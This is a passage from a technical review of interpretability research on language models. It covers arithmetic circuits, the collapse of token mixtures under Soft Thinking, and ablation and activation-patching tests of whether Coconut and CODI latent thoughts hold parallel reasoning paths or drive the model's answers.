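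Most of that MLP's contribution to addition comes from only 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of its total. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent. Keeping them and switching off all the others left accuracy at 86 per cent. The neurons fall into groups by period, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. Within a group, the neurons' outputs add up to an arrow that points at the right position on the circle.

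Copying part of the model's state from one task to another gave stronger evidence that the model computes a sum before naming a month. The researchers copied the relevant part of the state from "6+8=" into a question about months, expecting "February". Across months, weekdays and hours, such transfers gave the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time, and for months they worked about as well as the model normally does. In the opposite direction, copying from "six months after August" into a sum should produce 14. The model gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases, and the transfer never made it name a month. Even for questions about months that the model got wrong, the transfer often produced the right sum, so in those cases the mistake was in converting the number to a month.

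The steering test edits the circles directly. The researchers fitted probes on ordinary sums to find the two directions, $w_{\sin}$ and $w_{\cos}$, that span each circle. To set the sum to a new value $n'$, they changed the state for each period like this:

$$\tilde h = h + (\alpha r \sin\theta - \hat s)\,\hat w_{\sin} + (\alpha r \cos\theta - \hat c)\,\hat w_{\cos}, \qquad \theta = \frac{2\pi n'}{T}$$

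Here $\hat s$ and $\hat c$ are the state's current coordinates on the circle, $r$ is its distance from the centre, and $\alpha$ scales that distance. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. The edits moved answers towards their targets for months, weekdays and hours, although the probes had been fitted only on sums. However, the edits used $\alpha = 10$, which is ten times the normal distance from the centre. Feucht and colleagues conclude that these features alone may not fully override later computation, and Goodfire calls the account compelling but incomplete. The study also doesn't explain how the model turns 14 into February.

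Claude's last-digit route resembles the period-10 circle in Llama, and both models combine information about the last digit with information about size. The accounts differ on how the models represent size and on whether pair features or circles are the better description. Some of that difference may come from the tools, since a transcoder could break a circle into separate features. But Ameisen and colleagues found features in Claude for numbers that begin with particular digits, which a set of circles does not describe well. The two studies used different models, so their results don't establish whether Claude and Llama add in the same way.

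## When parallel paths survive training and when they collapse

When Claude or Llama adds two numbers, each parallel route supplies part of the same answer. Keeping rival candidates is harder, because the model has to carry both from one step to the next without settling on either. The two-layer construction shows that a transformer with suitable weights can do this. Whether a real model does so seems to depend heavily on its training.

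### Mixed tokens in a pretrained model

*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, by Junhong Wu and colleagues at Baidu, tests whether a model under Soft Thinking uses the whole mix of tokens it receives as input. The researchers had QwQ-32B work on problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, and collected nearly a million reasoning steps. They then ran the model on the same step with three different inputs: the full mix, only its most likely token, and only its second most likely token.

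Each run gives a probability distribution over the next token. To compare two distributions $P$ and $Q$, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. The JS divergence is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no tokens in common. Suppose "Spain" always leads to "Madrid" and "Venezuela" always leads to "Caracas". A model that followed both paths equally would split its output equally between the two capitals, and its JS divergence from either single-token run would be 0.22. Instead, QwQ-32B's output for the mix was almost identical to its output for the top token, and its divergence from the second token's output was often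 close to the 0.69 maximum.

The top token usually has most of the weight, so this test favours it. Wu and colleagues therefore picked steps where the top two tokens led to very different continuations, and set the weights by hand to 0.6 and 0.4. At each layer, they used the logit lens to list the ten leading tokens for the mix and the five leading tokens for each single-token run, then counted how many tokens each single-token list shared with the mix's list. The overlap with both runs grew in the first two or three layers. After that, the overlap with the first token's run rose to 100 per cent, while the overlap with the second token's run shrank. The second overlap stayed above zero only because the two continuations shared some tokens.

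The later layers evidently dropped the second token even though it had 40 per cent of the weight. The early overlap is weaker evidence that the model had begun two lines of reasoning, because at that depth the residual stream still contains much of the two embeddings the experimenters put there, and the logit lens is at its least reliable.

### A lead that grows by itself

A token that dominates one output also shapes the next mix, so its lead can grow from step to step. Wu and colleagues call this the greedy pitfall. They joined the top tokens of a Soft Thinking run into a text and compared it with text from greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely token. The Soft Thinking text was closer to the greedy text than ordinary sampled reasoning was, though less so as the runs went on.

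The lead would grow even in a model that handled mixtures perfectly. Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, supposes that the final hidden state for a mix of tokens A and B is exactly the same mix of their separate final states. The logits then mix in the same proportions, but the step from logits to probabilities is exponential. If A has weight $w$, and $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the output distributions for A and B alone, the probability of token $y$ is

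$$q_w(y) \propto q_A(y)^{w}\, q_B(y)^{1-w}$$

This is a geometric average, and feeding it back repeatedly distorts the weights. Let $u = 2w - 1$ be A's lead over B, which runs from −1 to 1. If neither continuation has an advantage in both branches, the lead changes like this:

$$u_{t+1} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{L\,u_t}{2}\right)$$

$L$ measures how much the branches' predictions of what comes next differ, and its critical value is 2. In the symmetrical case, $L$ exceeds 2 when each branch makes its own continuation more than about seven times as likely as the other branch's. At $L = 4$, a 55/45 mix becomes 60/40, then 69/31, 82/18, 93/7 and 97/3. Below 2, every mix drifts towards 50/50, which also loses information because a 70/30 mix and a 30/70 mix end up the same.

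Backour measured $L$ in two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, by running the branches separately and mixing only their logits. $L$ stayed mostly above 2, and mixes that started just above and just below an even split soon moved to opposite branches. Lowering $L$ with a temperature setting replaced this failure with the drift towards 50/50, and the switch happened near the predicted value.

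### What randomness changes

Soft Thinking is also deterministic. As *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) points out, the same context always produces the same mix, so repeated runs cannot explore different paths. Wu and colleagues tried adding noise to the weights, and the version that worked best uses the Gumbel-Softmax formula:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\left((g_i + \log \pi_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_k \exp\left((g_k + \log \pi_k)/\tau\right)}$$

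Here $\pi_i$ is the original weight of token $i$, $g_i$ is a fresh random number from the Gumbel distribution, and $\tau$ sets how evenly the new weights are spread. For example, Spain might have a weight of 0.6 and Venezuela 0.4, with $\tau = 0.5$. If the random numbers are 0.2 for Spain and 1.0 for Venezuela, the new weights are 0.31 and 0.69, so Venezuela leads. Over many draws, Venezuela leads 40 per cent of the time, matching its original weight.

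The researchers also tried noise from a Dirichlet distribution, another standard way to draw random weights. The table gives average percentage scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

| Model | Sampled text | Soft Thinking | Dirichlet noise | Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5 | 72.1 | 78.4 | 79.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.4 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 83.0 |
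| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0 | 79.2 | 83.1 | 83.4 |

Without noise, Soft Thinking did worse than ordinary sampling on all three models. This conflicts with the gain that Zhang and colleagues reported for QwQ-32B, though they used a different set of benchmarks. With Gumbel noise, Soft Thinking beat ordinary sampling by about one point at most. The researchers chose the noise settings after trying a range of values, which may account for some of that gain.

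Noise changes which token ranks highest, so different runs can take different paths, but it doesn't make a single run follow several. Wu and colleagues draw the same distinction. They attribute the remaining benefit to the extra information in a mix of tokens, which occasionally leads to a continuation that the top token alone would not have produced.

### How much there was to collapse

*The Illusion of Superposition?*, by Michael Rizvi-Martel, Guillaume Rabusseau and Marius Mosbach, looks for superposition of paths in models with only ordinary pretraining, models fine-tuned with Coconut, and models trained from scratch with Coconut.

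The researchers ran the pretrained QwQ-32B on 500 mathematics problems, once with Soft Thinking and once with written reasoning. Every 50 steps, they applied the logit lens at five depths and measured the readout's entropy. Entropy should stay higher under Soft Thinking if the model represents several options at once, but the two profiles were nearly identical. Because the two runs had produced different chains, the researchers also replaced a single mix with its top token and left the rest of the run unchanged. The hidden states before and after the replacement had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, and 0.998 in the smaller Qwen2-1.5B.

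These similarities are less striking than they look because one token dominated most of the mixes. The weights in QwQ-32B had an average entropy of 0.18, about what a 96/4 split between two tokens would give, compared with 0.69 for an even split. When the weights were more even, the tokens were often alternative prepositions or punctuation marks. A mix of such tokens doesn't represent two ways to solve a problem, even if the model preserves it perfectly.

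In a more informative version, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave the top 3, 10 or 15 tokens equal weight, and the middle-layer states were still close to those for the top token alone. Presumably the context still favoured that token. With three equally weighted tokens, QwQ-32B solved 94.0 per cent of the problems, compared with 97.1 per cent for written reasoning, but took about a quarter more steps.

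To see whether pretraining causes the collapse, the researchers tested Pythia-1B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. They fed it equal mixes of randomly chosen tokens. In the finished model, entropy dropped sharply in the last layers however many tokens were mixed, while in a copy with random weights it stayed near the maximum. Across the checkpoints, final-layer entropy started near the maximum and fell gradually.

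Entropy cannot show whether one of the mixed tokens won, however. An untrained model is unsure what comes next after an ordinary token too, and a trained one may confidently predict a word that has nothing to do with any single token in the mix. Backour used a more direct measure. If $h(1)$ and $h(0)$ are the hidden states for pure A and pure B, the state for a mix with weight $w$ on A lies this far along the line from B to A:

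$$\alpha(w) = \frac{\langle h(w) - h(0),\; h(1) - h(0)\rangle}{\lVert h(1) - h(0)\rVert^2}$$

A model that preserves the mix has $\alpha(w) = w$. Backour scored each model's preservation from 0 (an abrupt switch at the halfway point) to 1 (perfect preservation) and compared each model with five randomly initialised copies. At the last layer, Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 0.63 and its untrained copies scored 0.82. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 0.13 and its untrained copies scored 0.61. The architecture therefore causes some of the distortion, and training adds much more, especially in large models.

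The effect on the output can be extreme. Backour built a single vector that was half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky", and asked for its colour. Across six such word sets and ten phrasings of the question, "red" got 99.5 per cent of the probability instead of 50 per cent. The switch between blended country names in Claude was similarly abrupt.

### Fine-tuned models that already have the answer

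A Coconut model learns its own latent thoughts instead of using a mix of tokens imposed by an experimenter. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and three small open models from the SmolLM2 family on ProsQA. They removed the latent thoughts and checked which of the two candidate answers each model rated as more likely. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Written reasoning | Coconut | Coconut, thoughts removed |
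|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 85.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 72.7 | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 85.0 | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, so the models could answer nearly every question without them. Hao and colleagues' own comparison without latent thoughts supports the same conclusion. The small drop doesn't prove that the thoughts had no effect, because a backup route can hide the role of a removed part.

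The researchers also applied the output layer to each step and sorted the graph's nodes into groups. For the question about Tom, the correct next node at the start is terpus, dumpus is a wrong neighbour and lempus is the target. With written reasoning, the correct next node had the highest probability at the early steps, and the target did at the end. With Coconut, the target dominated from step 0. The model apparently found the answer while reading the question and then copied it from thought to thought.

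This readout would miss a search stored in directions that the output layer ignores, but the removal test does not have this limitation. There were exceptions in a test set of 500 questions, where GPT-2 answered 17 correctly with its thoughts and incorrectly without them. On those 17, the target had only about 25 to 35 per cent of the probability during the thoughts, so the thoughts may matter when the model doesn't find the answer immediately.

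Results on ProntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic questions, also showed no sign of step-by-step progress. The probability of the correct label was about 93 per cent before the thoughts began, fell to about 60 per cent during them, and recovered afterwards.

### Small models trained from scratch

Two-layer models trained with Coconut from random weights behaved very differently. On a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 symbols, removing the thoughts cut one model's accuracy from 94.5 to 13.8 per cent. At the intermediate steps, the correct next node had the highest probability, but its wrong neighbours kept a substantial share, as they would in a search frontier.

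The model's 13.8 per cent accuracy is far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between the candidates, so it must often have named some other node. During training, it had learned to predict the first node on the path after one thought, the second after two, and so on. Without thoughts, it may have answered as if it were at an earlier stage, so part of the drop in accuracy could come from the missing positions rather than the loss of what the thoughts contained. Matched controls, which keep the positions and change only their contents, can separate these two effects.

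Depth and width also affected how much the models relied on their thoughts. The table gives averages over three training runs. The last three models have about as many parameters as the two-layer one.

| Layers | Width | With thoughts | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 768 | 96.9% | 33.2% |
| 8 | 768 | 83.4% | 67.9% |
| 12 | 768 | 71.7% | 54.4% |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8% | 39.7% |
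| 8 | 384 | 81.6% | 73.2% |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4% | 70.0% |

For a fixed number of parameters, wide and shallow models did best and depended most on their thoughts. Extra depth did little to make up for a lack of width. The best model with at most 64 dimensions had twelve layers and reached only 68.3 per cent. This makes sense if a thought must hold many nodes at once, as in the two-layer construction.

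Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' averages over three runs suggest that greater depth leads to shortcuts, although they conclude from single runs that it does not. On average, the eight-layer models lost much less accuracy without thoughts than the two-layer ones did. On the shorter questions, the target also appeared early in the eight- and twelve-layer models, much as it did in fine-tuned GPT-2. Results for the deep models varied widely between runs.

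The low accuracy of the deep models may be partly a training problem. In similar experiments, *Emergence of Superposition* reports 67.4 per cent accuracy for a twelve-layer model with standard settings and 99.6 per cent after longer training at a lower learning rate. Its two-layer model with a width of 384 reached only 62.0 per cent, while a model of that size in Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' experiments reached 91.6 per cent. Width matters, but how much a model needs depends on the training set-up.

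### How training can keep several branches open

Each training example in these experiments shows one correct path, so a model has no obvious reason to learn to keep others. *Emergence of Superposition* offers an explanation for a simplified version of the two-layer transformer. The explanation depends on the index-matching logit, $\mu$, which measures how strongly a thought attends to edges that start at a node it contains.

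If node $v$ has coefficient $\lambda_v$ in the current thought, its coefficient in the next one is

$$\beta_v = \lambda_v + \mu \sum_{u \to v} \lambda_u$$

where the sum covers the edges that lead to $v$ from nodes in the thought. Any positive $\mu$ therefore extends the search by one step along every branch. But nodes with more incoming edges get more weight, and a large $\mu$ exaggerates the difference. Suppose a thought holds four nodes equally, each with a coefficient of 0.5. Two of them link to a new node X and one links to a new node Y. The scores of X and Y are then $\mu$ and $\mu/2$, so the model rates X as $e^{\mu/2}$ times as likely as Y. The ratio is 1.6 when $\mu$ is 1 and 7.4 when $\mu$ is 4. At 20 it is over 22,000, and the branch through Y has practically vanished.

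A very small $\mu$ is no use either, because the model then hardly distinguishes the nodes it can reach from the rest of the graph. The model needs a $\mu$ large enough to exploit the edges and small enough to keep exploring branches with few links. During training, $\mu$ changes at the rate

$$\dot\mu = \frac{\alpha}{n\sqrt{K}}\left(d_\star - F(\mu)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learning rate, $n$ is the number of nodes in the graph and $K$ is the number of nodes in the thought. $d_\star$ counts the edges from the thought to the correct next node. $F(\mu)$ is the average of the same count over all nodes, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. At first, the model spreads its predictions over many nodes that no edge from the thought reaches, so $F$ is low and $\mu$ rises. This shifts the predictions towards nodes with many edges from the thought, which raises $F$. $\mu$ stops growing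 when $F$ equals $d_\star$. If the correct node is Y, this happens before all the probability has moved to X.

The limit exists only if some other node has more incoming edges than the correct one. Otherwise $\mu$ grows without bound. This growth is harmless when all the new nodes have the same number of incoming edges, because they then get equal weight at any $\mu$.

In this theory, $\mu$ grows without limit when the loss rewards exploration by giving credit for the total probability of all reachable nodes. Such a loss never penalises the model for favouring X over Y, since both count as correct. Training on a single path does penalise this whenever the path goes through Y.

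To test the theory, the researchers trained a two-layer model and tracked the gap in attention logits between edges that start at the frontier and all other edges. When the model was trained on single paths, the gap levelled off at about 60 after about 125 passes through the data. With a loss that rewarded every frontier node, the gap was still growing after 150 passes. The model trained with that loss still answered 99.0 per cent of the test questions correctly, compared with 96.2 per cent for the single-path model, so high accuracy does not require a bounded $\mu$.

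The proof also relies on the favourable assumptions that the first layer already copies the edges correctly, that the current thought gives all reached nodes equal weight, and that attention is linear. Measurements by Zhu and colleagues showed that trained models spread this weight less evenly.

### A positive result from output probabilities

*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuned language models can hold several reasoning paths at once. Like Soft Thinking, its method, Latent-SFT, uses mixes of token embeddings as latent thoughts, but it trains the model to produce and use them. An encoder first reads a written solution and condenses every two or four tokens into a probability distribution over the vocabulary. Training requires the resulting mixes to contain enough information to predict the remaining steps and the answer.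 The language model then learns to generate the mixes from the question alone, with Gumbel noise added to its targets.

The method compresses reasoning well. A one-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 55.8 per cent on four sets of school mathematics problems with about 10 latent thoughts, compared with 53.8 per cent for a version that wrote about 57 reasoning tokens. Using raw hidden states instead of mixes lowered the average to 47.7 per cent.

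To find out whether the thoughts carried several paths, Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 write alternative solutions to each problem. They lined up each solution with the latent thoughts and added up the probability that every thought gave to the tokens at the matching place. If $m_{i,t}$ is this total for solution $i$ at thought $t$, and the comparison covers $T$ thoughts, their measure of effective global parallelism is

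$$s_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log(m_{i,t} + \varepsilon), \qquad P_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i P_i \log P_i\Big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that avoids the logarithm of zero. $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is 1 if all the support goes to one solution and 4 if it is spread evenly over four. The models averaged roughly 3 to 4, and most problems exceeded 1.7, the researchers' threshold for parallel reasoning. They describe 1.7 as equivalent to about a 70/30 split, though the formula gives 1.84 for that split and 1.7 for one nearer 78/22.

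$N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ can be high without parallel reasoning, because it averages over thoughts before comparing solutions. If the tokens of one solution get a probability of 0.6 at each of six thoughts and those of another get 0.3, the averages differ by a factor of two and $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is 1.89. But the probability of following a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the first solution is 64 times as likely as the second. The effective number of paths calculated from those odds is only 1.08.

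The formula also measures only relative support. If the thoughts gave almost no probability to any of the solutions, all the scores would be about equally low and $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ would be close to its maximum.

Overlap between the solutions adds to the problem. In one question, a farmer's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. One solution computes 3 + 4 = 7 and then (16 − 7) × 2 = 18, and another 16 − 3 = 13 and then (13 − 4) × 2 = 18. Many of the same numbers appear in both, so a thought about one partly supports the other. Each thought also stands for several tokens of a written solution, so it would be a mixture even if the model followed only one solution.

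$N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is therefore evidence that an observer can decode parts of several solutions from the model's output probabilities. It doesn't show that the model used more than one, and Deng and colleagues did not test this by editing the paths. In such a test on the duck problem, if both solutions contribute to the answer, replacing 13 with 12 in the thoughts should move the output towards (12 − 4) × 2 = 16, and replacing 7 with 6 should move it towards (16 − 6) × 2 = 20. A model that followed only one solution should respond to only one of these edits.

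### What separates the positive and negative cases

The best evidence for superposition of paths comes from shallow, wide models that could not answer without their thoughts. The models fine-tuned on ProsQA could answer without them, so training put little pressure on the thoughts to encode a search. Whether parallel paths survive training seems to depend more on whether a shortcut is available than on whether the task was designed to require a search.

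A training signal at every step probably also helps parallel paths survive. Gu and Fu (2026), in *Emergence of Frontier Superposition*, analyse a transformer that extends a graph search by one step per layer. They trained one version to match the ideal state, an equal mix of all the nodes reached so far, at every layer, and another to match it only at the last layer. In theory, the signal from the last layer weakens with each layer it passes back through, by the square root of the average number of branches per node. With four branches, each extra layer halves it. In a three-layer model, the final state had a cosine similarity to the ideal of 0.69 with training at every layer and 0.37 with training only at the last.

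This may help explain why Coconut did so much worse on ProsQA without its training stages. But Gu and Fu used the superposition itself as the training target, so their result shows how to teach it but not when it appears without being taught. The stages are also not enough on their own, since the fine-tuned models that did not use their continuous thoughts had gone through them.

More supervision may not produce more paths. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that latent thoughts can rely on shortcut features, and describes methods that counter this by tying each thought to a written step. If there is only one written solution, such methods could make the thoughts more meaningful without making them parallel. Adding valid solutions to the same problem didn't help Coconut or CODI in controlled experiments cited by *Rationale Distribution Distillation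 via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026).

The role of pretraining is harder to isolate. It clearly makes models bad at preserving mixes that an experimenter imposes, but learned thoughts may be different. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues first trained a small model to write out its steps and then trained it with Coconut, and its thoughts still assigned probability to several neighbours. So learning to predict written steps does not by itself rule out superposition, although brief training on one synthetic task is very unlike pretraining on ordinary text.

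The fine-tuned and from-scratch models also differed in more than their starting weights. The from-scratch models had a vocabulary of 40 symbols and simpler questions, and at each stage they learned to predict only the next node, while the fine-tuned models learned to write out all the remaining steps. Training GPT-2 from both pretrained and random weights, with everything else the same, would show how much pretraining contributes to the collapse.

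## Testing whether latent thoughts drive the answer

Hao and colleagues saw Coconut's probabilities spread over several nodes and then narrow, and took this as a sign that each thought carries a search frontier back into the model. If so, the pattern should disappear in a model that doesn't feed its thoughts back, and damaging the thoughts should make the answers worse. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*.

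### The search pattern without feedback

The researchers trained Coconut and CODI from GPT-2 and compared them with four controls. One control, pause-as-thought, keeps Coconut's format and training stages but removes the feedback, so nothing the model computes at one thought becomes input to the next. Its thought positions instead hold learned vectors that are the same for every question. Another control keeps the feedback but alters the curriculum. In 30 per cent of training updates, it trains the model on a stage other than the scheduled one.

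The remaining two controls had no latent training. One was a GPT-2 trained to write out its steps, and the other was GPT-2 as released, with no training on the task. The researchers inserted thought positions into both to see what results their measurement would give on models that had never learned to use them.

After $k$ thoughts, they made each model continue from the word "Every" and calculated the probability of each node $k$ steps from the root. A name such as "lempus" spans several tokens, so its probability is a product:

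$$p(\text{node}) = \prod_i p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{question},\ \text{thoughts},\ \text{Every},\ \text{token}_{<i})$$

The table gives the percentage of ProsQA questions in which the highest-rated of these nodes leads to the answer.

| Model | 1 thought | 2 thoughts | 3 thoughts | 4 thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 65.1 | 63.2 | 85.2 | 92.9 |
| Same curriculum, no feedback | 64.9 | 71.6 | 88.6 | 97.3 |
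| Feedback, perturbed curriculum | 90.7 | 89.1 | 86.6 | 70.9 |
| CODI | 64.4 | 51.0 | 66.7 | 78.6 |
| Written reasoning | 83.9 | 70.8 | 65.1 | 70.3 |
| GPT-2 without task training | 68.8 | 55.6 | 51.3 | 57.7 |

The model without feedback shows Coconut's pattern at least as clearly as Coconut does. Its probabilities also narrow in the same way. Between the first and fourth thoughts, its entropy (1 for an even spread over the candidates, 0 for all probability on one) fell from 0.51 to 0.13, compared with 0.47 to 0.14 for Coconut. The pattern reverses in the model trained on the perturbed curriculum, even though that model has feedback.

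The early spread is also less impressive than it looks, because after one thought the candidate nodes in Coconut had less than half a per cent of the probability combined. The entropy therefore describes how the model divided a negligible amount. The columns also cover different sets of questions, since 461 questions had at least two candidates one step from the root, but only 182 had at least two at four steps.

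In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the feedback again left the pattern in place. The perturbed curriculum did not invert the pattern in this model, so the inversion may be specific to GPT-2. The feedback result is more important because it held in both models.

The curriculum offers a simpler explanation for the pattern. At stage $k$, it trains the model to write step $k+1$ after $k$ thoughts, so prompting the model to continue from there may just bring out what it learned to write. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) makes a similar objection to Hao and colleagues' case study, which also had the model resume writing. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe projected Coconut's thoughts directly onto the vocabulary, the leading node was already the model's final answer.

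The model without feedback could still search within its twelve layers, where its positions can exchange information. But the pattern cannot be evidence that the search depends on feeding thoughts back into the model.

### Readable arithmetic in less accurate models

Aswal and colleagues also tested the idea that CODI uses its thoughts as a scratchpad for arithmetic. They applied the output layer to each thought on GSM8k problems and checked whether the decoded tokens matched an intermediate result in the written solution. In CODI, the match rate alternated sharply between positions, at 75.1, 0.5, 73.0 and 0.4 per cent. This could suggest that CODI writes a result at one thought and does something else at the next.

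Coconut also alternated, and so did the written-reasoning model at thought positions it had never been trained with, so CODI's training method can't be the only cause. The strict alternation disappeared in the Llama version of CODI.

The amount of arithmetic an observer could read in a model's latent thoughts was a poor guide to how many problems the model solved. Over all positions, the thoughts of the GPT-2 model without feedback matched intermediate results most often, at 62.1 per cent against 41.5 for CODI, but the model solved only 26.4 per cent of the problems, against CODI's 41.8. The thoughts of the Llama model with the perturbed curriculum matched an intermediate result only 9.0 per cent of the time, less often than those of a Llama with no training on the task, yet it solved 51.7 per cent of the problems, more than any other latent model in the comparison.

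### Removing the thoughts

A more direct test is to skip the latent thoughts and have the model answer immediately. The table shows the accuracy of the GPT-2 models in per cent.

| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, thoughts removed | GSM8k | GSM8k, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Same curriculum, no feedback | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
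| Feedback, perturbed curriculum | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

On ProsQA, the task that inspired the search claim, Coconut's score fell by one question in five hundred, which agrees with the removal results of Rizvi-Martel and colleagues. On arithmetic, Coconut lost most of its ability. The same training method can therefore produce thoughts that a model needs for one task but not for another.

The perturbed model is unusual because its thoughts clearly affected its answers but, on balance, made them worse. Without them, it got 184 arithmetic problems right that it had previously got wrong, and got only 74 wrong that it had previously got right.

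Removing the thoughts may hurt arithmetic partly because the format is unfamiliar. Coconut scores 7.7 per cent without thoughts, well below the 16.8 per cent that Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured for a GPT-2 trained to answer immediately. A fairer control keeps the thought positions and changes only their contents. Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced each thought with the average thought at that position over many other questions, which has no information about the question at hand.

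On ProsQA, the replacement changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points in any model. On GSM8k, it lowered accuracy by 26.0 points in the GPT-2 version of Coconut and 31.5 points in the GPT-2 version of CODI, so the contents of the thoughts matter in those models. Accuracy fell by 25.0 points in the Llama version of CODI, but by only 5.8 in the Llama version of Coconut. Removing the thoughts entirely had lowered accuracy by 21.1 points in Aswal and colleagues' Llama version of Coconut. The two teams trained their models separately, but the gap between 5.8 and 21.1 points suggests that much of the loss in the removal test came from the missing positions.

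### What training adds and what extra computation adds

If Coconut doesn't need its latent thoughts on ProsQA, something else must explain why it beats a model trained on answers alone. Dilgren and Wiegreffe first measured how early each model settles on its answer. They ended the latent phase after zero to five of the usual six thoughts and compared the model's answer with its answer after all six. For example, if the two answers match after two thoughts, differ after three and match from the fourth onward, the model needed four of its six thoughts, or 67 per cent, to reach a stable answer.

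By this measure, the GPT-2 version of Coconut needed none of its thoughts on ProsQA, CODI needed 4 per cent, and a model that writes out its reasoning steps needed 98 per cent. On GSM8k, the figures were 69 per cent for Coconut, 54 per cent for CODI and 99 per cent for written reasoning.

The comparison with a direct-answer model is unfair in one respect. Latent reasoning models see written solutions during training, while a model trained on answers alone never does. Some also go through the data more often: the GPT-2 version of Coconut made 50 passes, against 25 for the direct-answer model. To hold training constant, Dilgren and Wiegreffe used a method from Cywiński and colleagues and trained single models that can answer in three modes. Special tokens tell the model whether to answer directly, write out its steps or use latent thoughts. The training loss adds up the losses for the modes:

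$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}} + \beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{written}} + \gamma\mathcal{L}_{\text{direct}}$$

All three weights were 1, and the CODI versions also kept their distillation loss. Since every mode uses the same model weights and training data, a difference between modes reflects what the model does when it answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | ProsQA, direct | ProsQA, written | ProsQA, latent | GSM8k, direct | GSM8k, written | GSM8k, latent |
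|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 94.2 | 88.2 | 94.2 | 22.4 | 41.3 | 22.1 |
| Llama, Coconut | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.8 | 29.2 | 59.4 | 30.1 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 79.8 | 72.6 | 80.0 | 27.8 | 37.2 | 33.7 |
| Llama, CODI | 96.8 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 36.1 | 53.6 | 33.7 |

On ProsQA, the Coconut version of GPT-2 did as well when it answered directly as when it answered after latent thoughts. GPT-2 scored 76.0 per cent when trained on answers alone, so Coconut training raised its direct-answer score by 18 points. Training therefore accounts for almost all of the advantage that seemed to come from search in the latent thoughts.

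On arithmetic, only the GPT-2 version of CODI gained clearly from latent thoughts, scoring 5.9 points higher than with direct answers. But the arithmetic results are harder to interpret, because training in three modes seems to have weakened latent reasoning. The Llama version of CODI scored 33.7 per cent with latent thoughts, compared with 56.0 when Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained it in the ordinary way, and Coconut's score in GPT-2 fell from 33.1 to 22.1. Cywiński and colleagues, who trained the same kind of Llama model, found a gain of 4.9 points over direct answers, whereas Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a loss of 2.4. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's figures may therefore understate what latent thoughts contribute to a model that relies on them.

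### Moving thoughts into another question

Removing a model's latent thoughts shows whether it needs them to answer, but not whether they affect the answer when present, because a backup route may replace them once they are gone. Aswal and colleagues therefore used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that leaves the thoughts in place.

A clean run processes one question, and a corrupted run processes a second question with a different answer. A patched run repeats the second question with some internal states copied in from the clean run. For a site $s$, meaning a layer and one or more token positions, the indirect effect is

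$$\mathrm{IE}(s) = 1 - \frac{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\mathrm{patched}}}{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}$$

Each $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far a run's token probabilities are from those of the clean run, averaged over the tokens of the output.

Suppose the answer has two tokens. In the corrupted run, their divergences are 10 and 6, which average 8. Copying in the thoughts reduces them to 3 and 1, which average 2. The indirect effect is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, meaning the thoughts removed three quarters of the average divergence. A value of 0 would mean they removed none of it. If copying in the thoughts had raised the average to 10, the effect would be −0.25.

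On ProsQA, copying the thoughts had no effect in any of the GPT-2 models, even when the researchers copied all the thoughts together. Copying the states at the question's tokens had a large effect. For Coconut, it reduced the average divergence from 15.3 to 1.6, an indirect effect of about 0.90.

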